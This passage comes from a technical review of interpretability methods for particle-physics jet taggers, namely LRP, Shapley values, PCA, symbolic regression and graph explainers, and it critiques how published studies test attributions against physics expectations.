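The first term is the same for every jet, so only $\delta_k$ can help to separate the classes. MB8S receives $p_T$ divided by 1,000 GeV, a number between 0.55 and 0.65. If a linear network gave this input a weight of 2, its relevance would be between 1.1 and 1.3, but replacing it with an average of 0.6 would never change the output by more than 0.1. The input acts almost like a bias. LRP correctly attributes a large part of the output to it, but this high relevance does not show that the input helps to separate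 the classes.

This probably also explains why the toy radii passed. They vary from jet to jet independently of the class, so a large weight on them would add noise to the output, and training is likely to shrink it. A nearly constant input adds hardly any noise, and the bias can cancel its contribution, so training can leave its weight large. The success with $r_1$ and $r_2$ therefore does not extend to every uninformative input.

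Khot and colleagues propose ranking inputs by the average absolute value of $\delta_k$ instead, which they call mean absolute differential (MAD) relevance. This removes jet $p_T$ from the top of the list and agrees better with the other measures. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, however, because $\delta_k$ is occlusion with the average as the baseline, so the correction replaces LRP with a different method. *Interpretability Inspires*, a set of conference slides by Roy, Khot and Neubauer (2023), calculates $\delta_k$ by replacing the input with its average and points out that it is one of the leading terms in the Shapley value.

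Others have kept using it. *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025), for example, reports ΔAUC and MAD relevance for pairs of particles in a top tagger. Masking the pair formed by the two most energetic particles lowered the average probability assigned to top jets by almost 20%, about the same drop as in a network that Khot and colleagues had built to use such pairs.

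Khot and colleagues also trained new networks with some of the inputs left out:

| Network | Inputs | AUC | Background rejection at 30% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoDNN | all | 0.971 | 278 |
| TopoDNN | without the hardest particle's $p_T$ | 0.970 | 267 |
| MB8S | all | 0.980 | 796 |
| MB8S | without jet $p_T$ | 0.980 | 775 |
| MB8S | N-subjettiness with $\beta=1$ only, plus mass and $p_T$ | 0.976 | 516 |

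Dropping the hardest particle's momentum, which had only modest importance by ΔAUC and Shapley values, barely reduced TopoDNN's performance. The loss from dropping jet $p_T$ is also too small to matter, since two MB8S networks with all the inputs but fewer layers had rejections of 775 and 816. In the last row, background rejection fell by 35%, although Khot and colleagues call the performance almost identical to that of the full network because the variables with different $\beta$ are strongly correlated. This loss doesn't show in the AUC, and a similar one might not show in the top-five check on Z jets.

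A second uninformative input with high relevance appears in a tagger for Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks. Roy and Neubauer (2022), in *Interpretability of an Interaction Network for identifying H → bb̄ jets*, found that the inputs with the highest relevance were mostly those whose masking lowered the AUC most. But LRP also assigned high relevance to "track quality", a numerical code for how well the detector reconstructed a particle's track, which has almost the same distribution in both classes. Roy and Neubauer then trained a new network without this code, two vertex variables with low relevance, and 14 inputs whose masking had barely changed the AUC. Its AUC was 99.00%, compared with 99.02% for the original.

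In their slides, Roy and colleagues warn that explanations can be unreliable when a network's inputs mix codes with continuous quantities, differ in size by orders of magnitude, or are highly correlated. Agarwal and colleagues used toy jets without codes and drew the four expert variables independently within each class, so their test avoided at least two of these difficulties.

### Variation between trainings

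The four toy networks of Agarwal and colleagues performed almost identically, and $z$ and $\theta$ mattered most in all of them. The networks differed in how much relevance the lesser inputs received, such as the image, and in which combinations of $z$ and $\theta$ received the most. More training data did not remove these differences. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that once a network has learned the dominant variables, the others hardly affect the training loss, so training only weakly constrains how the network uses them. For the Z jets, they therefore averaged the relevance over several trainings and used the spread as an uncertainty. With only four trainings, that spread is uncertain by about 40%, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

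Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied the same problem with 100 trainings per setting. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets, including spoken letters and handwritten digits, and a larger convolutional network on two image datasets. In each setting they varied the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the random switching-off of neurons during training, or all three. They then counted how many top-ranked features were shared by pairs of networks that had similar accuracy and gave the same answer for the same input. The trends were similar for LRP, plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

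On tabular data, networks with different initial weights shared the fewest top features. The order of the examples and dropout mattered less. These sources of randomness differed less on images, but Apicella and colleagues used a different kind of network there, so they could not tell whether the data or the network was responsible. The results support the advice to train more than once, and they also support starting each run from different initial weights.

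Such variation does not by itself count against the attribution method, because a correct method must give different scores to networks that use different inputs. In the toy model, one network might rely mainly on $z$ and another on $\theta$, with both almost perfect. A stable score can also mislead. If every training run leaves a large weight on jet $p_T$, LRP will rank it high every time. To find out whether the variation comes from the networks or from LRP, one would have to test each network directly, for example by changing one expert variable at a time and checking whether the output changes most for the inputs that LRP ranks highest in that network.

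Explanations also depend on the type of network. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses Shapley values throughout and examines how explanations differ between types of model that make the same predictions. The recurrent and convolutional networks of Agarwal and colleagues are an early example of such a difference, though the LRP rules also differed between the networks.

Scores averaged over trainings describe the training procedure and may not describe any single network. If half the networks use only $z$ and the other half only $\theta$, the average gives each variable half the credit, even though no network uses both. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the spread alongside the average, or how often each feature appears among the top ones. A physicist who wants to explain the tagger that an experiment runs needs the scores for that tagger, and can use the other trainings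 to judge which parts of its behavior are accidental.

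## What happens to attribution when the observables are correlated?

Agarwal and colleagues drew the four expert variables of their toy jets independently within each class. In real jets, the observables are correlated because physicists compute all of them from the same particles. Shapley values are especially sensitive to this correlation because they require a rule for filling in missing inputs, and the two usual rules give different scores when inputs are correlated.

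### Why jet observables overlap

Some of the overlap is plain algebra. In a narrow jet, the two-point function $e_2$ with $\beta=2$ equals the squared mass divided by the squared $p_T$, so among jets of similar $p_T$ it is almost the same variable as the mass. With a small exponent it measures something else. At $\beta=0$ the distances drop out, and

$$e_2^{(0)}=\sum_{i<j}z_iz_j=\frac{1-\sum_i z_i^2}{2}=\frac{1-(p_TD)^2}{2}.$$

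Vent and colleagues use $\beta=0.2$ and write the function as $C_{0.2}$. With this $\beta$, increasing a distance from 0.01 to 0.4 only about doubles its factor in the sum, so $C_{0.2}$ stays close to a function of $p_TD$. Both also vary with the multiplicity. For example, if $M$ particles share the momentum equally, $p_TD$ is $1/\sqrt M$.

QCD adds its own correlations, because each further emission raises the multiplicity and usually widens the jet. Gluon jets also have more particles than quark jets and are wider, so mixing the two classes would correlate multiplicity and width even if they were independent within each class.

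### A tagger that ignores one of two correlated inputs

Suppose a tagger receives the multiplicity $x_1$ and the width $x_2$ but outputs $f=x_1$. Both inputs are rescaled to standard normal variables, with correlation $\rho$. The interventional Shapley value draws the missing inputs from the whole sample, while the conditional version draws them only from jets that match the known inputs. The table gives $v$, the average output when only the listed inputs are known.

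| Known inputs | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicity | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Width | 0 | $\rho x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

If the width comes second, it adds nothing in either version. If it comes first, it adds nothing in the interventional version and $\rho x_2$ in the conditional one, because a wide jet probably has many particles. Averaging over the two orders gives

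$$\text{interventional: }(x_1,\;0),\qquad\text{conditional: }\Big(x_1-\frac{\rho x_2}{2},\;\frac{\rho x_2}{2}\Big).$$

At $\rho=0.8$, an unusually wide jet of average multiplicity might have $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$. The tagger's output is then 0, which is also its average, and both interventional scores are 0. The conditional scores are −0.8 for the multiplicity and +0.8 for the width, even though the tagger doesn't use the width. These scores reflect how an observer's expectation would change, because the width suggests many particles and the count then turns out lower than expected.

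Rozenfeld (2024) derives this result for any linear function of two such inputs in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, and objects to the conditional version on causal grounds. If the multiplicity influenced the width, a causal version of the Shapley value would attribute $x_1$ to the multiplicity and zero to the width. If the width influenced the multiplicity, it would attribute $\rho x_2$ to the width and $x_1-\rho x_2$ to the multiplicity. The conditional value is the average of these two attributions, so it treats a correlation as if it were an influence in both directions.

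### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while conditional values are "true to the data" and are better for learning about the process that produced the data.

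Their example of the first case is a bank's loan model. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This outcome was almost inevitable, because for a linear model the interventional value of feature $i$ is

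$$\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. Still, an applicant who wants a loan needs to know this quantity.

The second example uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. When genes are correlated, a lasso may keep one and drop another that matters just as much. Conditional values spread the credit over correlated genes, so they ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top than interventional values did. Interventional values did about as well when they were applied to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated inputs, instead of the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds,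 while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional values can also reveal proxies. In a mortality model that did not include body mass index, they still assigned it credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. This could help an auditor who suspects a model relies indirectly on a forbidden feature, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

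The main objection to interventional values is that they evaluate the model on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. Jets have similar constraints. A jet with ten particles must have a $p_TD$ of at least $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, but an interventional calculation may combine a multiplicity of ten with a $p_TD$ of 0.2 from a jet with 60 particles. No jet can have both values, so the training data do not determine what the network outputs for them.

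When observables are correlated, interventional and conditional scores can differ greatly. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1-9x_2$ then agree on every possible jet. At $x_1=x_2=1$, their interventional scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), while their conditional scores are all (½, ½). Someone who cares only about a tagger's behaviour on real jets has good reason to prefer conditional scores. Rozenfeld accepts that impossible inputs, here those with $x_1 \neq x_2$, are a problem, but considers it a practical one, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that researchers can at least partly fix.

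Conditional values have a more serious problem when the goal is to test whether an attribution method finds what a network uses. Any observable that separates the classes well is correlated with the output of any good tagger, so conditional values will usually give it credit whether or not the tagger uses it. Agreement with theory would then be nearly guaranteed, and would be weak evidence about what the network uses. Interventional values are better for this test, as long as someone also checks how much they depend on impossible jets.

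One way to avoid impossible inputs is to build the constraints into the calculation. In *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Carrazza and colleagues (2026) do this for parton distributions, which describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. They can compute each Shapley value exactly because there are only eight distributions, which gives 128 combinations of the other seven. When they change some distributions, they rescale the others to keep the total momentum fixed. But the score for one distribution then includes the effects of rescaling the rest. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues partly attribute their largest scores, for changes near half the proton's momentum, to this rescaling.

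Shapley values also depend on the background sample, which supplies values for the missing inputs. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) generated data from a known formula with two inputs. When they gave the inputs a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values seemed to shrink because the average output over the background sample had changed. With the original, uncorrelated background, the values looked essentially the same as before. In a second experiment, they added two redundant inputs, which were linear combinations of the first two, and two inputs of pure noise. The scores changed substantially, and adding up the parts did not recover the original values. But this experiment required a new network, which was free to use the redundant inputs, so some of the change may reflect a real difference between the networks.

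### Boosted trees on top jets

*Boosted top tagging and its interpretation using Shapley values*, first released in 2022 and published in 2024, shows how overlap affects a ranking of the observables themselves. In the 2022 version, the taggers are boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They were trained on 600,000 top jets and 600,000 gluon jets with $p_T$ between 500 and 600 GeV. First, a separate tagger was trained on each of six families of observables, always including the jet mass.

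N-subjettiness ratios gave the highest AUC, 0.964, compared with 0.952 to 0.960 for the five families of energy correlation functions. In the tagger that used these ratios, mass had the highest average absolute Shapley value, followed by $\tau_{32}$ and then $\tau_{21}$, each with two values of $\beta$. One would expect this order for three-prong jets from a particle of known mass.

The ranking of the observables changed when the study combined all 49 in one tagger for the same jets. The N-subjettiness ratios had performed best on their own, but in the combined tagger they contributed less than the energy correlation functions. The two families carry much of the same information, so once the trees use one, the other adds less. An observable that ranks low in the combined tagger may therefore still be a good discriminant, and removing one that ranks high may not make the tagger worse.

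The mass ranked high in every separate tagger except the one trained on the simplest correlation functions, where the two-point function ranked first. With $\beta=2$, that function is almost the same as the mass, so the trees probably had two versions of the mass and could split on either.

The 2022 text identifies TreeExplainer as the program that computed the scores but does not specify the value function. The ranking could therefore credit only the observables the trees split on, or it could also credit observables that are merely correlated with them.

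### Five directions inside a quark–gluon tagger

Vent and colleagues studied the overlap through a network's internal representation. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the 64-number summary in ParticleNet-Lite, their compact version of ParticleNet. They then trained small classifiers on the leading components. Five components were enough to match the full network's AUC of 0.902, and the first alone gave 0.879.

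To interpret the components, they looked for observables correlated with each:

| Component | Best match | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First | number of particles, plus a measure of how varied their types are | 0.96 |
| Second | width of the jet after removing its dependence on multiplicity | 0.84 |
| Third | fragmentation: how evenly the particles share the momentum, after removing multiplicity and width | 0.68 |
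| Fourth | none found | – |
| Fifth | share of the energy in charged particles | – |

The correlations in the table follow from the Gaussian mutual information that Vent and colleagues report. The rank correlation between the first component and the width is 0.63, but it drops to 0.06 once the part of the width that depends on multiplicity is removed.

Even so, the names fit less closely than the correlations suggest. Multiplicity alone gives an AUC of 0.839, and adding the variety of particle types raises it to 0.849. The first component reaches 0.879, close to the 0.884 of a network given seven observables. So the small part of the first component that these two observables don't capture accounts for 0.03 of AUC, more than the other four components add combined.

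The order of the components is also a poor guide to their importance, because the analysis ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Leaving out either the second or the fifth component lowers the AUC to 0.893, while leaving out the third lowers it only to 0.898.

Vent and colleagues found these directions on Pythia jets and also tested them on Herwig jets. All five together worked about as well as components computed from the Herwig jets, but the first alone gave only 0.641 and the second 0.801. The directions as a group transferred to the Herwig jets better than their individual meanings did. Schosser, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) have since applied information geometry, another way to analyse the structure of internal representations, to quark–gluon tagging and to a three-class jet tagger.

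### Shapley values with an unexpected sign

The Shapley values in the study explain small networks that Vent and colleagues trained on observables, not ParticleNet-Lite itself. The first of these networks received the multiplicity, the width, $p_TD$ and $C_{0.2}$, and reached an AUC of 0.863. It could use only the information in those four observables, so its Shapley values are at best indirect evidence about the larger ParticleNet-Lite.

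Low multiplicity and low $C_{0.2}$ pushed the score towards "quark", as expected. Low width pushed it towards "gluon", although quark jets are usually narrower. Vent and colleagues attribute this to the Shapley program, which replaces the conditional distribution of the missing inputs with their overall distribution, making its scores interventional. They argue that at a given multiplicity, a narrow jet should count as evidence for a quark.

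But the negative scores may describe the network correctly. Suppose gluon jets exceed quark jets on average by 1.4 standard deviations in multiplicity and 0.8 in width, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two within each class. From multiplicity alone, we would expect gluon jets to be wider by $0.7\times1.4=0.98$ standard deviations, but they are wider by only 0.8. So at equal multiplicity, gluon jets are narrower than quark jets, and a good tagger should count low width as evidence for a gluon. Measuring how the network's output changes with width at fixed multiplicity, on realistic jets, would show which explanation is right.

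Vent and colleagues then replaced the width with a ratio that is less correlated with multiplicity,

$$r_\lambda=\frac{\sum_i z_i\,\Delta R_i^{1/2}}{\sum_i z_i^2\,\Delta R_i},$$

where $\Delta R_i$ is a particle's distance from the jet's axis. The AUC rose to 0.872 and the scores for the multiplicity, $r_\lambda$ and $C_{0.2}$ became easy to interpret. The scores for $p_TD$ remained misleading, in their view, because it still falls as the multiplicity rises. With a larger set of correlated inputs, the sign for $C_{0.2}$ reversed, and it lost first place to the multiplicity. They regard its earlier first place as an artefact. That is plausible, but each set of inputs needed a new network, and the networks may really have depended on $C_{0.2}$ in different ways.

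Their final set has three nearly uncorrelated inputs: the multiplicity, $r_\lambda$, and a fragmentation variable from which they subtracted the parts that vary with multiplicity and width. The ranking then matched the order of the principal components. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose the three inputs to imitate those components.

Chen and colleagues also recommend independent inputs, because the interventional and conditional values then agree. But inputs can be made uncorrelated in more than one way. For the tagger $f=x_1$, if we keep the multiplicity and replace the width with the leftover $x_2-\rho x_1$, the multiplicity gets all the credit. If we instead keep the width and replace the multiplicity with $x_1-\rho x_2$, the width is credited with $\rho x_2$, even though the tagger and jets are the same. The choice of decorrelation therefore determines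 which observable gets the shared credit before the attribution method runs. Vent and colleagues gave it to the multiplicity. Theory supports this choice as a description of jets, but it does not follow from anything in the network.

### Formulas for the tagger

Finally, Vent and colleagues looked for short formulas that reproduce a network's output. Their program, PySR, starts with many candidate formulas, alters and combines them, and keeps those that are accurate and simple. The targets were again networks trained on observables. For the multiplicity $n$ alone, the best formula for the probability of a quark jet was

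$$0.94\,\tanh\!\Big[21036\,\Big(0.005+\frac1n\Big)^3\Big],$$

which gives 0.94 for 20 particles, 0.48 for 40 and 0.20 for 60. Its AUC of 0.839 is the same as that of the much simpler $17.7/n$, because both rank the jets by multiplicity. The longer formula only gives more accurate probabilities.

The best partner for the multiplicity was $r_\lambda$, although its own AUC is just 0.637. The pair reached 0.860 with

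$$(1.1-n)\,\tanh\!\Big[181.1\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r_\lambda}}+\frac{0.003}{n^3}\Big)^3\Big],$$

where $n$ is now in hundreds of particles. This formula bears on the puzzling sign of the width. Halving all the angles in a jet leaves $n$ unchanged and multiplies $r_\lambda$ by $\sqrt2$. For a jet with 40 particles and an $r_\lambda$ of 100, the probability of a quark falls from 0.36 to 0.27. At fixed multiplicity, then, the formula treats a narrower jet as more gluon-like, just as the supposedly distorted Shapley values did. It describes a different network, and $r_\lambda$ also depends on how the particles share the momentum, so this is a hint and not a proof.

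With seven observables available, the program found a formula that uses five of them and has the same AUC as the network it imitates, 0.874. An anonymous referee of the first version, *How to Deep-Learn the Theory behind Quark-Gluon Tagging* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025), objected that the choice of observables was ad hoc and that hyperbolic tangents hardly ever appear in QCD calculations. The second complaint is partly answerable. If $p_q$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of a jet's measured values for quarks and gluons, and the two classes are equally common, the probability of a quark is

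$$\frac{p_q}{p_q+p_g}=\frac12\Big[1+\tanh\Big(\frac12\ln\frac{p_q}{p_g}\Big)\Big],$$

so a hyperbolic tangent is natural in a tagger's output. The five-observable formula contains the cube of one, however, and that has no such interpretation.

The referee also complained that the study describes Pythia and not nature. On Herwig jets, the AUC dropped to 0.801 for the five-observable formula and 0.804 for ParticleNet-Lite. This limits what the study can show about real quarks and gluons, but a network trained on Pythia is still a fixed function that an attribution method should describe correctly.

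The formula is a less reliable guide to that function than its accuracy suggests. When Vent and colleagues ran the search five times at the same complexity, they got five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. In one, the multiplicity enters as a separate term, $0.56/n$. In another, its fourth power multiplies a combination of the other four observables. The formulas give nearly the same scores on real jets because the observables are correlated, but they can give different predictions for a change in only one observable.

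## Do attributions on particles and splittings land where theory expects?

A network that takes a jet's particles as input does not receive observables such as $\tau_{21}$ or width, so an attribution method can only score the particles, the links between them, or the splittings that produced them. Theory still predicts where high scores should fall if the tagger works the way a physicist would. In a top jet, for example, they should fall on whatever separates the three prongs.

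### Links between particles in ParticleNet

Mokhtar, Kansal and Duarte (2022), in *Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?*, trained ParticleNet on the Top Quark Tagging reference dataset. Their network has three blocks. The first links only particles that are close in direction, while the later ones can link particles on opposite sides of the jet.

Mokhtar and colleagues used LRP to trace the output for 10,000 test jets back to these links. If particle $i$ has relevance $R_i$, its link to neighbour $j$ receives

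$$R_{ij}=\frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{j'}e_{ij'}}\,R_i,$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the value the network computed for that link. They repeated the calculation on ten untrained networks with random weights, a null control that few studies of jet taggers include.

In the trained network, the five most relevant links of the last block spanned larger distances in top jets than in QCD jets. In the untrained networks, these distances were almost identical for the two classes, so jet shape alone does not produce the difference.

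They then asked whether the relevant links join different parts of the jet. They defined the parts with the Cambridge–Aachen algorithm, which repeatedly merges the two closest branches regardless of momentum. Undoing the last two mergers leaves three subjets. With an untrained network, the results were again similar for the two classes. After training, more of the most relevant links joined different subjets in top jets than in QCD jets.

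Mokhtar and colleagues conclude that the network learns to use observables such as the number of prongs. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that training makes the network compare distant parts of a jet, and more so in top jets. The number of subjets doesn't show how many prongs a jet has, because every jet is divided into three subjets. In a one-prong QCD jet, the second and third subjets may be little more than stray particles.

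A network that computed only the jet's mass could also produce this pattern. The mass comes mostly from pairs of energetic particles that are far apart, and in a top jet these usually lie in different prongs. Repeating the analysis on QCD jets with the mass of a top quark would help distinguish the two explanations.

It would also help to know what share of *all* the links in the trained network's last block join different subjets. If that share is as high as it is among the most relevant links, the finding is about how the network builds its graph, and LRP adds nothing to it.

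Mokhtar and colleagues list the choice of subjet algorithm as a limitation. *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging* (2024) uses a different algorithm and examines the attention weights of a Particle Transformer, which link particles within and between subjets. It sets the number of subjets by class, using three for top quarks that decay to three quarks and four for Higgs bosons that decay to four. This fits the physics better, but the comparison then assumes the expected number of prongs.

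### The Lund plane and truth masks

Mokhtar and colleagues left open how relevant links relate to N-subjettiness and the energy correlation functions. Patel and Ganguly took up this question with networks that receive a jet's splittings instead of its particles.

They cluster a jet with the Cambridge–Aachen algorithm and then undo the mergers one at a time. Each step separates a harder branch from a softer one. If the branch that splits has transverse momentum $p_T$, the softer part has a share $z$ of it, and the two are an angle $\Delta$ apart, then the relative transverse momentum of the splitting is

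$$k_T=z\,p_T\,\Delta.$$

Each splitting is one point on the Lund plane, whose axes are $\ln(R/\Delta)$ and $\ln k_T$, where $R = 0.8$ is the jet radius.

For the invented Jet A, the algorithm first merges the particles at positions 0 and 0.1 and then adds the one at 0.4. At a jet $p_T$ of 450 GeV, undoing these mergers gives two points:

| Splitting in Jet A | $z$ | $\Delta$ | $k_T$ | $\ln(R/\Delta)$ | $\ln k_T$ |
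|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two hard cores | 0.30 | 0.39 | 52 GeV | 0.73 | 3.95 |
| The soft particle | 0.14 | 0.10 | 4.5 GeV | 2.08 | 1.50 |

Soft gluons fill the Lund plane almost evenly, as in the derivation of the quark–gluon AUC of 9/13. A heavy particle adds a hard splitting in a predictable place. If a particle of mass $m$ decays into two light quarks that share its momentum equally, the angle between them is $2m/p_T$ and $k_T$ equals $m$. A Higgs boson with a mass of 125 GeV and a $p_T$ of 700 GeV should then appear near $\ln(R/\Delta)=0.8$ and $\ln k_T=4.8$.

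Patel and Ganguly trained three networks on such splittings from JetClass: LundNet, a graph network designed for the Lund plane, and versions of ParticleNet and the Particle Transformer. The jets came from QCD, Higgs bosons decaying to a charm quark and its antiquark, and top quarks decaying to three quarks. Each splitting had five features: $\ln z$, $\ln\Delta$, $\ln k_T$, the logarithm of its mass $m$, and the azimuthal angle $\psi$ of the emission. They explained each network with GNNExplainer, GNNShap and GradCAM.

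Truth masks built from the simulator's record define where the attribution scores should fall. Each mask is made by following the quarks from the decay through the shower and marking the splittings that descend from the decay. A top jet's mask contains the splittings that lead to the three prongs, and a Higgs jet's mask contains the primary splitting and its immediate descendants.

They planned to measure the overlap between mask and explanation as the number of splittings in both, divided by the number in either. If a mask marks five splittings, an explanation highlights eight, and four belong to both, the overlap is 4/9. But they report no overlap scores for any of the nine combinations, so they never test an attribution numerically against the masks. Such scores would also need to be compared with those of a simple rule, such as picking the splittings with the highest $k_T$.

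### Where the three methods put the weight

The published maps show the Lund plane with each splitting weighted by its attribution. For Higgs jets in the Particle Transformer, GNNShap's map peaks at $\ln k_T$ of 4 to 6 and $\ln(R/\Delta)$ of 1 to 2, and is nearly empty elsewhere. This roughly fits the expected position of the decay, though the angles are slightly smaller than expected.

The interpretation of the top jets is harder to accept. Patel and Ganguly interpret the weight at $\ln(R/\Delta)$ of 3 to 4 as the top quark's decay into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the weight at 4 to 5 as the W's decay. These values correspond to angles between 0.005 and 0.04. But for a $p_T$ of 500 to 1,000 GeV, the angle between a top quark's decay products is about 0.35 to 0.7, and the two quarks from a W with a $p_T$ of 1,000 GeV cannot be much closer than 0.16. Values of 3 to 5 would suit $\ln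 k_T$, so the text may refer to the wrong axis. As written, it does not show that GNNShap found the two decays.

GNNExplainer and GradCAM spread their weight over the whole plane. Their maps for Higgs jets peak at about 0.10, compared with 0.35 for GNNShap. GradCAM gives its highest weights to soft radiation at small angles. Patel and Ganguly explain that GNNShap highlights the links most responsible for the output, while the other two also highlight soft radiation that the network uses as context.

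The definitions of the methods could also produce the same disagreement. GNNShap assigns little attribution to a soft splitting whose links barely change the predicted probability. GradCAM can score the same splitting highly if it has received information from a hard neighbour. GNNExplainer's result depends on its penalty for links.

The maps also exaggerate the importance of crowded regions, because they add up the weights of all splittings in a cell. Twenty soft splittings with a weight of 0.05 each look as bright as one hard splitting with a weight of 1. A method that gave every splitting the same weight would reproduce the ordinary Lund plane, including its many soft emissions. Dividing each weighted map by the unweighted one would give the average weight per splitting and remove this effect. Deleting only the soft splittings and checking whether the network's output changes would test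 whether it uses the soft radiation.

The methods disagree on individual jets as well as in the maps. For each jet, Patel and Ganguly averaged every feature over the splittings, weighted by attribution score, and compared the averages across methods. In LundNet, the averages of $\ln\Delta$ from GNNExplainer and GNNShap had a correlation of +0.39 for top jets but −0.29 for Higgs jets, so when one method gave more weight to wider splittings in a Higgs jet, the other tended to give more weight to narrower ones.

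### Removing the important splittings

A removal test checks whether the highlighted part of a jet matters to the network. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives the correct class for the full graph $G$, and let $E$ be the part that the explanation selects. Patel and Ganguly compute two fidelity scores:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=f(G)-f(G\text{ without }E),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=f(G)-f(E).$$

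If an explanation contains what the prediction depends on, removing it should destroy the prediction, so $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ should be close to 1. Keeping only the explanation should preserve the prediction, so $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ should be close to 0. GNNShap's explanations of the Particle Transformer gave this result for Higgs and top jets, and $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ was closer to 1 at high $p_T$.

For QCD jets, $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ was close to 0, meaning that removing the links marked as important barely changed the score. Patel and Ganguly argue that a QCD jet has no decisive splitting. The network recognises it by the overall pattern of soft radiation, which survives the removal of any small part.

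A simpler possibility, familiar from the graph benchmarks, is that QCD is the network's default answer. The network would then still classify any piece of a QCD jet as QCD, so no highlighted part could matter. Both explanations predict $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ and $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ near 0 for QCD, which matches the GNNShap results.

The results for the other two methods, GNNExplainer and GradCAM, complicate both accounts. When Patel and Ganguly removed the links these methods chose, some QCD jets did lose part of their score. The methods may have picked out soft radiation that the network uses, or removing their links may just have taken out more of the jet.

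The size of the removed part is unclear. The text describes selecting links with a weight above 0.5, but a figure caption refers to the 15 highest-ranked links. GNNShap's scores for all the links in a jet add up to a difference between two probabilities, which is at most 1, so hardly more than one link could exceed 0.5 unless the weights were rescaled first.

The test also favours GNNShap, which computes its scores by the same kind of removal. A jet with many links missing is also unlike anything in the training data, so removing even arbitrary links might change the network's output. Patel and Ganguly propose the right control, removing the same number of links at random. They expect the effects of random and targeted removal to differ for Higgs and top jets but match for QCD jets, and they leave the experiment to future work.

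### Correlations with $\tau_{21}$, $\tau_{32}$ and $C_2$

For the comparison with theory, Patel and Ganguly return to the weighted averages. If splitting $j$ has weight $w_j$ and feature value $F_j$, the jet's average is

$$\bar F_w=\frac{\sum_j w_jF_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They then correlate this average with the observable over many jets. The table shows some of their results for the full $p_T$ range:

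| Jets, observable and feature | Network | GNNExplainer | GNNShap | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, $\tau_{32}$ with $\ln k_T$ | LundNet | 0.01 | −0.42 | −0.14 |
| | ParticleNet | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| | Particle Transformer | −0.16 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| Higgs, $\tau_{21}$ with $\ln\Delta$ | LundNet | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| | ParticleNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| | Particle Transformer | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
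| QCD, $C_2$ with $\ln\Delta$ | LundNet | 0.59 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| | ParticleNet | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| | Particle Transformer | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits. Patel and Ganguly also define, but do not report, a Spearman rank correlation within each jet between the weight of a splitting and its contribution to the observable. That would test much more directly whether the important splittings are the ones $\tau_{32}$ depends on.

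The study reports a correlation of +0.65 between $\tau_{21}$ and $\ln k_T$ for Higgs jets between 500 and 700 GeV, using GNNShap on the Particle Transformer, and calls this its strongest result. It concludes from this that the network has learned something close to functional equivalence with $\tau_{21}$.

Their table gives −0.36 for this case, and its largest entry is 0.58, for $\ln\Delta$ in Higgs jets above 800 GeV. The number 0.654 appears in another table, which compares GNNExplainer with GNNShap for the same network, jets, feature and $p_T$ range, so they probably took it from there by mistake. Even if the correlation were 0.65, it would account for only 42% of the variation in $\tau_{21}$.

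The negative sign also makes more sense. In a two-prong jet with the axis on the harder prong, $\tau_1$ is about $z\Delta$, which is $k_T/p_T$ for the main splitting. Hence

$$\tau_{21}=\frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}\approx\frac{\tau_2\,p_T}{k_T},$$

and $\tau_{21}$ should fall as $k_T$ rises. In the same way, $\tau_{32}$ should fall when the splitting that creates the third prong has a larger $k_T$, which fits the −0.57 for top jets. But these relations follow from the definitions of the observables. Any weights that favour hard splittings would tend to reproduce them, whether or not they came from a network.

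### The missing baseline

The weighted average can correlate with an observable even when the weights contain no information at all. It splits exactly into two terms,

$$\bar F_w=\bar F+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,F)}{\bar w},$$

where the plain average $\bar F$, the average weight $\bar w$ and the covariance all run over the splittings of one jet. Only the second term depends on how the method distributes its weights. In Jet A, the plain average of $\ln k_T$ is 2.73. A method that gives 90% of the weight to the hard splitting raises it to 3.71, so the weights contribute 0.98 and the jet itself supplies the rest.

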